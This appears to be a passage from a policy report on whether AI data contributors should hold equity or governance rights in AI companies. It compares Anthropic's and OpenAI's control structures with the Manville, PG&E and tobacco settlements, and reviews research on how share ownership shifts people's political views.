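At the two best-known AI developers, the size of a holding is a poor guide to its power.

| Holder | Share of the company's value | Directors it can appoint |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google, in Anthropic | 28% | None |
| Anthropic's founders, through their special share | None from this share | Three of seven |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven |
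| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | All |
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | 27% | None |

Anthropic's argument for its trust applies closely to data contributors. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over how it affects them, but the general public can't. Normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have little reason to protect outsiders. Anthropic created the trust's special shares in 2023 so that most directors would eventually answer to the trustees as well as to shareholders. The trustees must balance shareholders' interests against those of people the company affects. They also receive notice of certain major changes to the business.

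In the model's terms, the trustees have no share of the profit, so they don't lose money when the company cuts back. But they have no particular connection to contributors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

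The trust influences the company mainly through the directors it picks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can't order the company to delay a model or delete a dataset. The directors they pick can also lose their majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post by loops (2026), reported in October that one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

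Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic included this option because the arrangement is an experiment. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, according to loops, so outsiders can't check how large that majority must be. Employees have their own class of shares, which lets them vote only on certain matters, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Those votes could be important if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

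OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) points out that Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation does but doesn't appoint the board. The Foundation's power comes from a special "Class N" share, which would let it keep control even if it sold its entire 26% stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Anthropic's non-voting shares are also called Class N.

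The Foundation also has a safety committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this with California's attorney general in October 2025. It is the clearest example at either company of power over conduct that doesn't depend on owning shares. But Stokel-Walker reports that chief executive Sam Altman or his delegate still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to step in to prevent a release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's. The Foundation's 26% stake also gives it a financial reason to let the company grow, which Anthropic's trustees don't have.

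OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on formal powers. In November 2023 its board fired CEO Sam Altman, which it had an undisputed right to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. A later review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than a worry about safety. Still, a body representing data contributors would have fewer allies inside the company than that board did.

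### Rights that could make a small stake matter

Ordinary votes would give contributors little influence. A contributors' fund with 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general vote, while the founders have 50.1%. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' percentage. The fund's votes could matter if the founders fell out with each other, because the founders' special share then generally follows the votes of the Class A holders, according to Popular AI.

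Small shareholders can also propose resolutions, which at least draw attention to an issue. Hart and Zingales describe a church that owned Walmart shares and tried to make the board oversee sales of dangerous products. US rules have let companies exclude proposals about "ordinary business" unless they raise a significant policy question, and companies and shareholders often disagree about which proposals do. A proposal about pirated training data might raise such a question, while one about which websites to scrape might not.

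A single board seat would give the contributors' representative access to information and a chance to object before a decision is final. On a board of seven, the representative's vote would decide the outcome only when the other six directors were evenly split. The representative would also owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, and usually couldn't share confidential information with contributors.

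A right to inspect records could be more useful than a board seat. Delaware law lets shareholders see some company records for a proper purpose, but since 2025 it has mostly limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Contributors would need a contract that gives them access to lists of training data, records of deletion requests and the results of safety tests. The contract should also let them give evidence of a violation to a regulator or court. The settlement master in the Clearview deal could inspect the company's books twice a year to protect the value of the stake, but someone checking whether the company had deleted people's photographs would need different records.

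A veto is the only right that lets a minority change a decision by itself. It could cover a few specific actions, such as collecting a new kind of personal data, ignoring opt-outs or releasing an AI model that has failed an agreed safety test. In the model, a veto on any scale above 3 makes the company choose 3, however small the holder's stake.

A veto can fail if its holders can sell it. For example, lifting the limit might raise the company's profit by $4 million but do $8 million of harm to contributors. If the veto holders bear all of that harm, the company can't profitably pay them enough to make up for it. If they bear only a tenth, they lose $0.8 million, so they could accept $2 million to lift the limit and leave the other contributors $7.2 million worse off. A deal is possible whenever the holders bear less than half of the harm. A veto reliably protects the other contributors only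 if the holders can't trade it for money, or if a trustee with a duty to everyone affected controls it.

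## When injured people or states depended on the company that caused the harm

The model above shows when a stake gives its holders a reason to oppose restrictions on a company, but not whether real holders act on that reason. Three large groups outside AI have been in that position. People made ill by asbestos came to own most of Manville, the company that sold it. Californians who lost homes and relatives in wildfires owned a quarter of the utility whose equipment started the fires, through a trust. Most US states still collect money that depends on how many cigarettes Americans smoke. The three groups behaved differently, largely because the harm did not affect the company's value in the same way in each case.

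### Asbestos victims and Manville

Manville made pipe insulation, roofing and other products from asbestos, whose fibres can cause cancer decades after someone breathes them in. When it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, it faced thousands of claims from people who were already ill and expected many more from people who would fall ill later. Under its reorganisation, which took effect in late 1988, a trust took over the claims and the company stayed in business without them.

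The trust received almost every kind of payment that people now propose for data contributors. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) listed $615 million from Manville's insurers, $200 million in cash and a note, $75 million a year for 24 years starting in 1991, up to 20% of Manville's net earnings, and 24 million new shares. Those shares were about half of the company's common stock. The trust also held preferred stock that it could convert into common stock, raising its holding to about 80%.

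Much of this money was due years later, and the claims far exceeded the forecast. The trust was expected to receive 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its whole life, at about $25,000 each, for a total of at most $2.5 billion. By the spring of 1990 it had already received about 150,000 claims and was settling them for an average of about $42,000. At that rate they would have cost $6.3 billion. To cover the $3.8 billion difference by selling its 24 million shares, the trust would have needed nearly $160 per share, an impossible price for a company that had just left bankruptcy.

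The trust nearly ran out of cash, and new claimants faced a wait of decades. In July 1990 a federal judge, Jack Weinstein, halted most payments while the parties renegotiated. Manville agreed to add up to $520 million. Regular payments resumed only in 1995, at 10% of what the trust judged each claim to be worth, whereas most people who settled in 1989 had received the full amount. After another surge of claims in 2001, the trust cut the rate to 5%.

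By the mid-1990s the trust held about 80% of the shares, enough to replace the whole board. It used this power mainly to get cash out of the company. In 1996 Manville, by then renamed Schuller, sold its packaging business and paid a special dividend, of which the trust received more than $700 million. In 2000 the trustees decided to sell the company so that the victims' money would no longer depend on one business. One buyout fell through, according to SourceWatch's *Johns Manville Corporation*, and in December Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway agreed to pay $13 a share. The trust owned about three-quarters of the shares by then, so it received roughly $1.5 billion.

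Manville had left the asbestos business before the trustees received any shares, so they never had to choose between protecting the victims' money and ending the harm. They may have faced a milder version of that choice over fibreglass, which had become one of the company's main products. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glass wool as a possible cause of cancer in 1988 and reversed that judgement for ordinary insulation in 2001. For most of the time in between, asbestos victims stood to gain financially if regulators cleared glass wool, though that isn't evidence that the trustees tried to influence anyone.

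### Fire victims and PG&E

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to northern and central California. Its equipment started a series of fires there between 2015 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which destroyed much of the town of Paradise. PG&E told shareholders in its *Joint Notice of 2021 Annual Meetings* (2021) that it had pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter over the 84 people who died in the Camp Fire.

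PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and offered the victims $13.5 billion, half of it in shares. It had already agreed to pay $11 billion, all in cash, to holders of insurance claims, many of them hedge funds, according to KQED's *PG&E Victims Weigh Rare Stock-Funded Trust Amid Market Turmoil*. Cecily Dumas, a lawyer who negotiated for the victims, said the shares were a way to maximise what survivors could receive. She hoped the share price would rise because PG&E would have access to a new state fund for future fires.

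PG&E Fire Victim Trust's *Schedule 13D* (2020), its first filing with the markets regulator, shows that the trust received 476,995,175 shares, or 24.6% of the company, on July 1, 2020. It received another 748,415 in August. The shares had to trade at about $14.12 each to be worth the promised $6.75 billion, but they were then trading at around $9, which made them worth $4.3 billion.

The table shows the shares and payments from that point on. Where the trust published only the total proceeds of several sales, the price shown is their average.

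| Date | Event | Price per share | Part of each award paid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Trust receives most of its shares | About $9 | None |
| July 2021 | PG&E says it may have started the Dixie Fire | $8.75 | 30% |
| January and April 2022 | Trust sells 100 million shares | About $12 | 45% from February |
| October 2022 to January 2023 | Trust sells 190 million | About $14.80 | 60% from late January |
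| April and July 2023 | Trust sells 120 million | $17.56 in July | 60% |
| December 2023 | Trust sells the last 67.7 million | About $17.70 | 60% |
| October 2026 | Trust makes its final payment | None left | 71.25% |

In all, the sales raised a little over $7 billion, more than PG&E had promised. Victims still received only 71.25% of their awards because the awards were so large. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) reports that it awarded $19.57 billion to 66,530 eligible people and had paid out $13.96 billion by the end of October. Even if the shares had been worth the full $6.75 billion on the first day, the $13.5 billion total would have covered only 69% of the awards.

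The shares therefore don't explain the final shortfall, but they made the outcome much less certain. The trust could have paid about 56% of each award if it had sold all its shares at $8.75, but only about 34% if they had become worthless. A few hundred people had received partial payments by the end of 2020. When the trust began its first general round of payments in March 2021, it paid only 30% of each approved award. PBS's *Most fire victims are still waiting to be paid* explains that the trust was keeping a buffer in case the share price fell to zero.

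### What the delay cost, and what victims said

Jamali reported in *Year Ends With California Fire Victims Waiting For Compensation* that by late 2020 only 499 of about 80,000 survivors had received anything. Checking tens of thousands of claims would have taken time even with an all-cash fund, but the shares added to the delay. The trust had to agree not to sell any shares for 90 days while PG&E raised money from other investors. It then spent months setting up a tax arrangement that let victims keep the full proceeds of each sale, and it didn't sell any shares until January 2022.

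Tammy Spirlock, who lost her house in the Camp Fire, estimated that rebuilding it would cost $700,000. Someone with an award of that size would have received a total of $210,000 after the first general round, $420,000 by early 2023 and just under $500,000 by the end, eight years after the fire. In Marketplace's *PG&E ties compensation of victims to its future through stock* (2021), Spirlock asked, "How is owning stock in a company like that going to help us?" The law professor Ken Ayotte told the programme that he could not think of a reason why fire victims were the best people to bear the risk.

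Others objected to being tied to PG&E as well as to the financial risk. Lisa Williams, another Camp Fire survivor, told KQED that depending on the company's shares was "psychological torture". Three of the 11 members of the committee that represented victims in the bankruptcy resigned in the spring of 2020, after the shares had lost half their value in a month. PG&E points out that victims voted overwhelmingly for the plan. Jamali reports that KQED found irregularities in that vote, including ballots that reached people after the deadline. Victims were also choosing between this plan and further delay, so a yes vote is weak evidence that they wanted the shares.

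Some victims feared that the shares would weaken pressure on PG&E. Michael Sweet, a lawyer who had sought to represent the committee, said the company seemed to be using victims as "human shields" against proposals to break it up or put it into public ownership. Anyone who favoured a break-up, he said, would have to explain why fire victims should lose money. Will Abrams, who lost his home in 2017, worried about becoming a "bargaining chip" used to avoid pressing PG&E on safety. Karen Erickson, another survivor, was more sympathetic. She said the company needed a lot of money to strengthen its system, so "it's important that we don't bring them down to zero".

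Erickson's point is reasonable, and she might have made it without owning any shares. These statements show that victims, their lawyers and the company all understood that the stake might change people's minds, but not that it did.

### Whether the shares gave victims a reason to want safety

New fires reduced the value of the PG&E shares held in trust for victims of earlier fires. In July 2021 PG&E said that it might have started the Dixie Fire, and within about a week its shares had lost roughly 8% of their value. When the share price was lowest, the trust's holding was worth $4.16 billion, about $2.5 billion less than promised, according to Bloomberg's *Fire Victims See PG&E Settlement Burned Up in California Blaze* (2021). PG&E shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want fewer fires, whereas owning shares in Clearview is a reason to want more searches.

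But shareholders also dislike some measures that prevent fires. KQED reported in the summer of 2021 that both the fire and PG&E's plan to bury power lines, which would be safer but very expensive, had unsettled the company's share price. A fire victim who cared only about the trust's value would have wanted PG&E to stop burying lines once the next mile would cost the company more than it saved in damages, while a family living under the remaining lines would have wanted it to continue.

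The trust had little power over such decisions. It could vote freely with shares amounting to 9.9% of the company, and it had to vote the rest in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so that they didn't affect the result. On matters directly related to the environment or safety, however, it could vote every share as it chose. This design is appealing for data contributors because it concentrates their power on the company's conduct. But it probably gave the trust little influence at PG&E, since shareholders mostly vote on directors and executive pay, and rarely on how to maintain power lines.

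The trust didn't want a larger role either. Its lawyers told the markets regulator in a letter, PG&E Fire Victim Trust's *Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Rule 16a-2(d)(1)* (2021), that the trust took no part in managing PG&E and had accepted the voting limits to give up "any semblance of control". Individual victims had no votes and couldn't sell their claims to one another, which Schaack's proposal for equity settlements would allow. The trustee received a flat monthly fee, which removed any personal reason to gamble on the share price.

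PG&E's later victims got better terms. People harmed by the Dixie Fire were to receive cash, according to In These Times' *After Getting Burned By Wall Street, California Fire Victims Fight*. The earlier victims are still trying to recover the remaining $5.6 billion. On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law that requires state regulators to study how utilities could make up such shortfalls (Vasek, 2026, *Newsom signs law to help Camp Fire survivors seek full settlement awards*). Survivors campaigned for the law, and the regulators' recommendations are due by 2028, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims* (2026). The trust sold its last share in 2023, so victims can now ask for more of PG&E's money without reducing the value of their own compensation.

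### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states, which had sued them to recover the cost of treating smokers. The states received no shares. Instead, the companies agreed to make yearly payments with no end date, then expected to total about $206 billion over the first 25 years. In simplified form:

payment = base amount × inflation adjustment × (1 − 0.98 × fall in the companies' cigarette sales since 1997)

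If cigarette sales fell by half, the payment to the states would fall by 49% before the inflation adjustment. That adjustment adds at least 3% a year, so when smoking declines by about 3% a year, the states' income in dollars stays roughly level. But they would still receive more if people smoked more. In the early 2000s, each extra pack brought the states about 40 cents in total.

The settlement reduced smoking by making cigarettes more expensive, as the per-unit royalty does in the economic model. The companies passed on the cost by raising wholesale prices 45 cents a pack, about a fifth of the retail price at the time. Economists usually find that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts smoking by about 4%, so a rise of a fifth would imply a fall of about 8%. Cigarette sales fell by about 10% between 1998 and 2000. Schaack also credits the settlement's effect on prices with reducing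 smoking. By 2022 sales had fallen from about 460 billion cigarettes a year to about 174 billion, but higher taxes, smoking bans and vaping account for much of that.

The states also won marketing limits that barred the companies from aiming advertisements at young people, selling merchandise with cigarette brands on it, paying for their products to appear in films, and sponsoring events with large youth audiences. These limits apply however many cigarettes a company sells. The Clearview class, which also agreed to a payment that would grow with the company's business, got no such limits.

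In return, the states gave up their past claims and the right to sue over the companies' future sale of cigarettes in the ordinary course of business. To protect their payments in full, states also had to pass and enforce laws that made small cigarette makers outside the settlement put a similar sum per pack into escrow, an account held by a third party. Without these laws, the small companies could have undercut the large ones and limited the price rise. But the laws also made the states responsible for protecting the market share of the companies they had sued.

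### Bonds backed by future payments

Many states and local governments didn't want to wait for the yearly payments, so they sold bonds backed by them. Suppose a state expects $100 million a year for 30 years. Investors who want a 6% return would pay about $1.4 billion for those payments, and the state could spend that money at once.

These sales can reduce the conflict of interest. Most of the bonds are repaid only from settlement money, so if smoking falls faster than expected, the investors lose money and the state owes them nothing more. A state that has sold all of its payments this way has no financial reason to want cigarette sales to stay high. But some states sold only part of their payments, and others promised to help cover a shortfall.

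The bonds were also expensive. By 2014 some governments had raised about $3 billion from a type of bond that pays nothing for decades, and had promised to repay about $64 billion. In recent years states have spent only about 3% of what they collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes on programmes to prevent smoking or help people quit.

### The Illinois appeal bond

In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers into believing that "light" cigarettes were safer. A company that wants to delay paying while it appeals usually has to post an appeal bond, a guarantee that the money will be available if it loses. The judge set Philip Morris's bond at $12 billion. The company said it couldn't raise that much, might have to file for bankruptcy, and might miss an April payment of more than $2 billion to the states.

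More than 30 state attorneys general then asked the judge to accept a smaller bond. Their offices had helped bring the earlier lawsuits against the industry, but state budgets now relied on the settlement money. The verdict had also unsettled the market for tobacco bonds, and California postponed a sale. In April the judge reduced the bond requirement to a $6 billion note and $800 million in cash, and Philip Morris paid the states. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2005, ruling that federal regulators had allowed the companies to use the word "light".

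The attorneys general had a respectable argument. A bond too large for a company to post makes an appeal almost impossible, and this verdict was later overturned on appeal. They also didn't ask the judge to change the verdict. Still, they sided with the company on a question that mattered a great deal to the smokers who had sued it, and they did so because they needed its money. States had also acted before there was any threat of bankruptcy. In 2000 Florida capped appeal bonds at $100 million while a jury there was considering damages against the cigarette companies, and many other states later passed caps.

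The same states have repeatedly raised their cigarette taxes, from an average of about 40 cents a pack in 1998 to nearly $2 now, although this reduces the sales on which their payments depend. One reason is that the settlement gives each state a fixed percentage of a national total. If a state entitled to 2% persuades a resident to smoke one pack fewer, the states together lose 40 cents in payments, but that state loses less than a cent. It also keeps all the revenue from its own tax. A bankruptcy, by contrast, would have stopped the largest company's payments to every state at once.

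### The three cases compared

| | Manville | PG&E | Tobacco settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of claim | Shares, fixed payments and part of the profits | About half cash and half shares | Yearly payments tied to cigarette sales |
| Voting power | About 80% at its peak | Free use of 9.9% of the votes; all its shares on safety and the environment | None |
| Ability to sell | Sold its controlling stake to Berkshire Hathaway | Sold all its shares between January 2022 and December 2023 | States can sell future payments to bond investors |
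| Did the harmful conduct continue? | No, the company had already left asbestos | Yes, its equipment was linked to more fires | Yes, but smoking fell and marketing limits applied |
| What the holders did | Took dividends, then sold the company | Waited for a better price and stayed out of management | Sought a smaller appeal bond, but also raised cigarette taxes |

Neither of the two trusts used its shares to change how the company behaved towards the public. The trustees' main duty was to pay claims, and giving up money to make strangers safer might have breached it. If data contributors want a trust to press an AI company on its conduct, the founding documents must explicitly give the trustees that purpose.

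### How far each resembles a claim on an AI company

Manville most resembles an AI developer that has already stopped the disputed practice, for instance by deleting its pirated books and retraining its models without them. Few developers are in that position, because a model trained on disputed data usually stays in use. The trust's cash shortage is more relevant, because a fund for data contributors might also have limited money and a growing number of claimants if people discovered years later that a company had used their work. Manville's trustees protected late claimants by cutting everyone's payments. An AI fund that paid early claimants in full could run out of money in the same way.

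PG&E is the closest match to an equity settlement with a company that keeps operating. It also shows why the type of harm matters. A fire is an accident that costs the utility money, so its shareholders want to avoid it, at least up to a point. A data breach or a ruling against pirated training data would similarly hurt an AI company's share price. But when a company profits from the conduct itself, as Clearview does from collecting faces, shareholders gain when it does more of it. Contributors who owned part of a typical AI developer would probably have both interests, wanting it to avoid lawsuits and leaks while collecting as much useful data as it lawfully could.

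Waiting to sell shares would be riskier for AI contributors than it was for PG&E's victims. PG&E is a regulated monopoly and its shares traded on an exchange throughout, so the victims' trust could wait three years for the price to nearly double. A private start-up's shares might be impossible to sell for years, and the start-up might not survive.

The tobacco settlement most resembles a levy on what AI systems produce, such as Schneier and Raghavan's fee per word. But the tobacco companies could pay the states and remain profitable because most smokers kept buying at the higher price, whereas many AI customers could switch to free models. The people harmed had no direct claim on the settlement money. States received it and mostly spent it on other things, much as a publisher can keep the fees for a writer's work.

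States probably found it easier to keep fighting smoking because each state bears only a small part of the loss when it discourages its own smokers. A national AI dividend fund would bear the whole loss from every restriction the national government imposed, so that government would face a stronger conflict between regulating a company and owning part of it than any one state has faced with tobacco.

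## Whether owning a share changes what people want from a company

Supporters and critics of public ownership often both predict that owning a share of AI would make people more favorable to it. RadicalxChange argues that a public that owns part of AI has a reason to support it, but also reports a worry that people paid to own AI might stop objecting to how it is used. Some industry leaders hope a public stake would improve AI's image, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and President Trump said it would make Americans partners in the technology.

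People who buy shares may already like the company or trust markets, so comparing shareholders with everyone else reveals little about whether owning a share changes what people want. A few researchers have avoided this problem by giving shares to randomly chosen people.

### Israelis who traded shares before an election

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) studied 1,345 Jewish Israelis around the March 2015 election. They put 309 people in a control group and offered the others shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian banks, telecoms companies or stock indices. Each week, participants could trade up to 10% of their holdings, and lost that 10% if they didn't enter a decision.

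The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't guess the purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This seems to have worked. Of the 840 people who took part in the trading and were asked what the study could teach researchers, only one mentioned the election.

Israeli parties differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and the left is more willing to negotiate. The people offered assets voted further to the left:

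| Vote in 2015 | Control group | Offered assets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Centre, other or none | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Right | 35.8% | 31.2% |

The study deliberately included extra centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. After Jha and Shayo corrected for this, the left gained 4.3 percentage points and the right lost 5.1.

The results don't support the idea that participants voted left to protect their money, even though peace talks tend to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices. About a third of the participants had to cash out just before the election, and their votes changed at least as much as those of people who still held assets. Doubling the stake from $50 to $100 made little difference.

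Learning is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. The people offered assets started reading more financial news and became more optimistic about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy, though they didn't expect to gain more from it personally. Their changed view of the economy accounts for only about 16% of the effect on votes.

When the researchers reached 943 of the participants a year later, those offered assets were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

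The study's main limitation for AI is its choice of shares. Jha and Shayo avoided individual companies with overt ties to defence or extensive business in the West Bank. They therefore tested whether following the market changes people's views of a conflict that hurts the whole economy, not whether the owners of a weapons maker would want the conflict to continue. People who owned part of an AI company and had to vote on regulating it would be in a position more like that of the weapons maker's owners.

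### Investing and political values in Britain

*How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) describes a similar experiment from 2016, in which people received £50 (about $70 at the time) to invest over six weeks. The researchers' later summary on VoxEU, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, reports on 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never invested in shares. Some traded real shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce with real money. Others used pretend money, or invested in assets that followed the results of American sports teams.

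Trading real shares with real money moved people to the right on questions about inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift was 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by 7.5 points, from about 24%. Participants also moved to the right on market regulation and taxes, but not on spending for the unemployed. The shift in values had largely persisted a year later.

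The result on regulation is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that ownership could make people more sceptical of regulation in general, including rules unrelated to their own shares. But the experiment's questions were about financial markets, and someone who wants lighter rules for banks might still want safety tests for AI models.

Margalit and Shayo found no effect among people who traded with pretend money, and only a small, statistically insignificant one for the sports assets. Real money therefore seems to have mattered in England, although the amount hardly mattered in Israel. Both findings make sense if people need some money at risk to pay attention, and then change their views because of what they learn. Investment returns also made little difference, which is further evidence against simple self-interest. Margalit and Shayo did find greater confidence that ordinary people can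 invest successfully.

Jha (2026), in *Resisting Populism through Financial Market Exposure*, used the same experiment to study the Brexit referendum. Trading raised the proportion who voted to stay in the European Union by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points, though the statistical evidence for this overall effect is borderline. Trading also raised the proportion who associated the EU with economic prosperity by 4.5 points, from 17.2% in the control group. That change in belief could explain about a third of the effect on votes, while the size of the stakes and the direction of share prices did not explain the effect.

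Shares in companies from elsewhere in the EU had more influence on people who already felt European, while shares in British companies that benefited from EU trade had about the same influence whether or not people felt European. But trading didn't influence people by making them feel more European. If Americans react the same way, a fund of American AI companies might persuade people who would be unmoved by shares in foreign ones.

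### Shareholders asked to vote against their own company

The closest test of the worry about AI used shares in Starbucks. In *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership*, Bernard, Cade and Hodge (2018) gave 269 business students at three American universities a $20 investment each. Students were assigned at random to receive shares in either Starbucks or one of three other companies (Microsoft, Procter & Gamble or 3M). Several months later, the researchers asked how likely the students were to vote for a regulation that would hurt Starbucks financially.

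On average, the Starbucks shareholders were no more protective of the company than the others, and they didn't buy more of its coffee. But they reported more discomfort about voting for measures that would hurt Starbucks. Ownership also affected regulatory views more among older students and US nationals, who are more likely to vote. The researchers had planned these comparisons in advance, but with so many outcomes and subgroups, some differences could appear by chance.

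The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 135 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about a third of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much answers vary. In Israel, the assets changed attitudes towards peace by about an eighth of a standard deviation. If Starbucks shares had changed students' views on regulation by that much, this study would probably have missed it.

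Medina, Mittal and Pagel (2021), in *The Effect of Stock Ownership on Individual Spending and Loyalty*, found much stronger loyalty among real shoppers, using data from an app that gives customers shares in the companies where they shop. People who received a grant of a company's shares doubled their weekly spending on its brands, and a survey suggested that loyalty was the main reason. Spending also rose by 40% at the stores people had picked when they joined the app, but this figure is harder to interpret because shopping there earned them more shares.

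The shoppers had signed up for a loyalty scheme, whereas the students received randomly assigned shares. Data contributors who were angry with an AI company would start with less goodwill than either group. Buying more coffee from a company is also a much smaller favour than opposing a law that would protect other people from it.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Experiments with $50 are weak evidence of how people respond to payments that arrive every year for decades. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, close to what Sanders's AI fund might pay.

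Alaskans have strongly resisted cuts to the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on government, and 83% said no. Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget deficit. He became very unpopular and dropped out of the 2018 race, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising much larger payments. In a 2017 survey for the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, nearly two-thirds of Alaskan voters said they would rather pay a state income tax than lose the dividend.

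Jay Hammond, the Alaska governor who introduced the Permanent Fund dividend, intended it partly to give residents a personal reason to stop politicians from spending the fund.

There is much less evidence that the dividend makes Alaskans favour oil companies. Most have long supported drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, and in 2020 about 58% of voters rejected higher taxes on the largest oil fields. But oil also provides jobs and pays for much of the state government, so Alaskans have reasons to support it even without a dividend. Some supporters of the 2020 tax argued that it would help pay for larger dividends, so a voter who cared only about the dividend might have voted for the tax, much as states raised cigarette taxes while collecting tobacco money.

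Alaska's dividend also depends little on current oil production. The state puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the fund, but these deposits now add only around 1% a year to the fund's value. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, so a resident who wanted a bigger dividend next year would gain more from a rise in global share prices than from a new oil well.

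Alaska's experience suggests that recipients would fight to keep an AI dividend. But Sanders's fund would tie the dividend much more closely to one industry than Alaska's fund does, so Alaska's experience can't show how recipients would vote on a rule that reduced it. OpenAI's proposed fund, which would also own other kinds of businesses, is more like Alaska's.

### Gas royalties and support for drilling

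American landowners often own the gas under their land, which is rare in other countries. A company that wants to drill pays them to sign a lease, then gives them a royalty on the gas it sells. Pennsylvania law sets the minimum royalty at 12.5%. The landowner therefore earns more as drilling produces more gas, but drilling also brings noise, lorries and a risk of polluted water to the neighbourhood.

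People who have signed drilling leases tend to support drilling more than people who haven't. Kriesky and colleagues (2013) surveyed two neighbouring Pennsylvania counties and found more support in families that had signed a lease. Jacquet (2012) found a similar link among landowners in the north of the state. Neither study can show how much of the difference the money caused, since people who already liked drilling were more willing to sign.

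Some landowners own only the surface, because an earlier owner sold or kept the gas rights separately. They can suffer the disruption from drilling without receiving royalties. Collins and Nkansah (2015) surveyed surface owners in West Virginia and found that those without the gas rights viewed drilling more negatively. Many of these splits happened generations ago, so the current owners' opinions didn't cause them. But owners aren't randomly assigned to the two groups, because buyers can check who owns the gas before they choose a property.

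Landowners still objected to gas companies that paid them royalties. Thousands in Pennsylvania complained that Chesapeake Energy was deducting excessive costs from their payments, and the state's attorney general sued the company in 2015. Their complaint was mostly about money, not how the company drilled. Data contributors who receive royalties might also become very good at checking an AI company's accounts without taking much interest in what its models do.

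### When an offer of money lowers support

Offering people money can also make them less willing to accept something. In 1993, shortly before a vote on a proposed nuclear waste site, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept the site. They then asked the same people again, this time with an offer of yearly payments for every resident. The offers ranged from $2,175 to $8,700 per person, which was a lot even in Switzerland.

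Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance among 305 residents fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when researchers offered money. In a second survey of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that some residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, and that payment made accepting it a transaction instead. Residents might also have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, but the researchers found little support for this in residents' answers. Those answers were hypothetical, though, and people behaved differently when the money was real. In 1994 the affected town, Wolfenschiessen, voted for the site after the developer had offered the community yearly payments. Voters in the wider canton blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002.

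Other studies have asked similar questions in different ways, with mixed results:

- Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, had already surveyed 1,001 Nevadans. Yearly payments didn't significantly reduce opposition, which depended more on the perceived danger to future generations and on trust in the government department in charge.
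- In 2005 four South Korean cities held competing votes on a site for less dangerous waste, which came with about 300 billion won (roughly $300 million) for the winner. Nearly 90% of voters in Gyeongju said yes.
- Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues ran a randomised choice experiment in 2022 and concluded that payments could help to overcome local opposition.

The Swiss result therefore doesn't apply everywhere, but it is a useful warning for AI companies. Payment seems most likely to backfire when people see the question as a matter of duty or principle. An author who lets researchers use her books for free might be insulted if a company offered her $5. The woman who told the Clearview court that she wanted the bad behaviour to stop would probably not have changed her mind for a larger share.

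The Swiss residents were also deciding whether to permit something in return for money. AI companies have mostly used people's data already, so people would receive a dividend whether or not they approved. The dividend might cause less resentment than an attempt to buy consent, but it might cause more if people saw it as a way to buy their silence.

### What Americans say about sharing AI wealth

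In a June 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 US adults, 69% supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was 64% when the question named Sanders as a backer, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). Support might fall further if respondents first heard that the fund could reduce investment or lose half its value.

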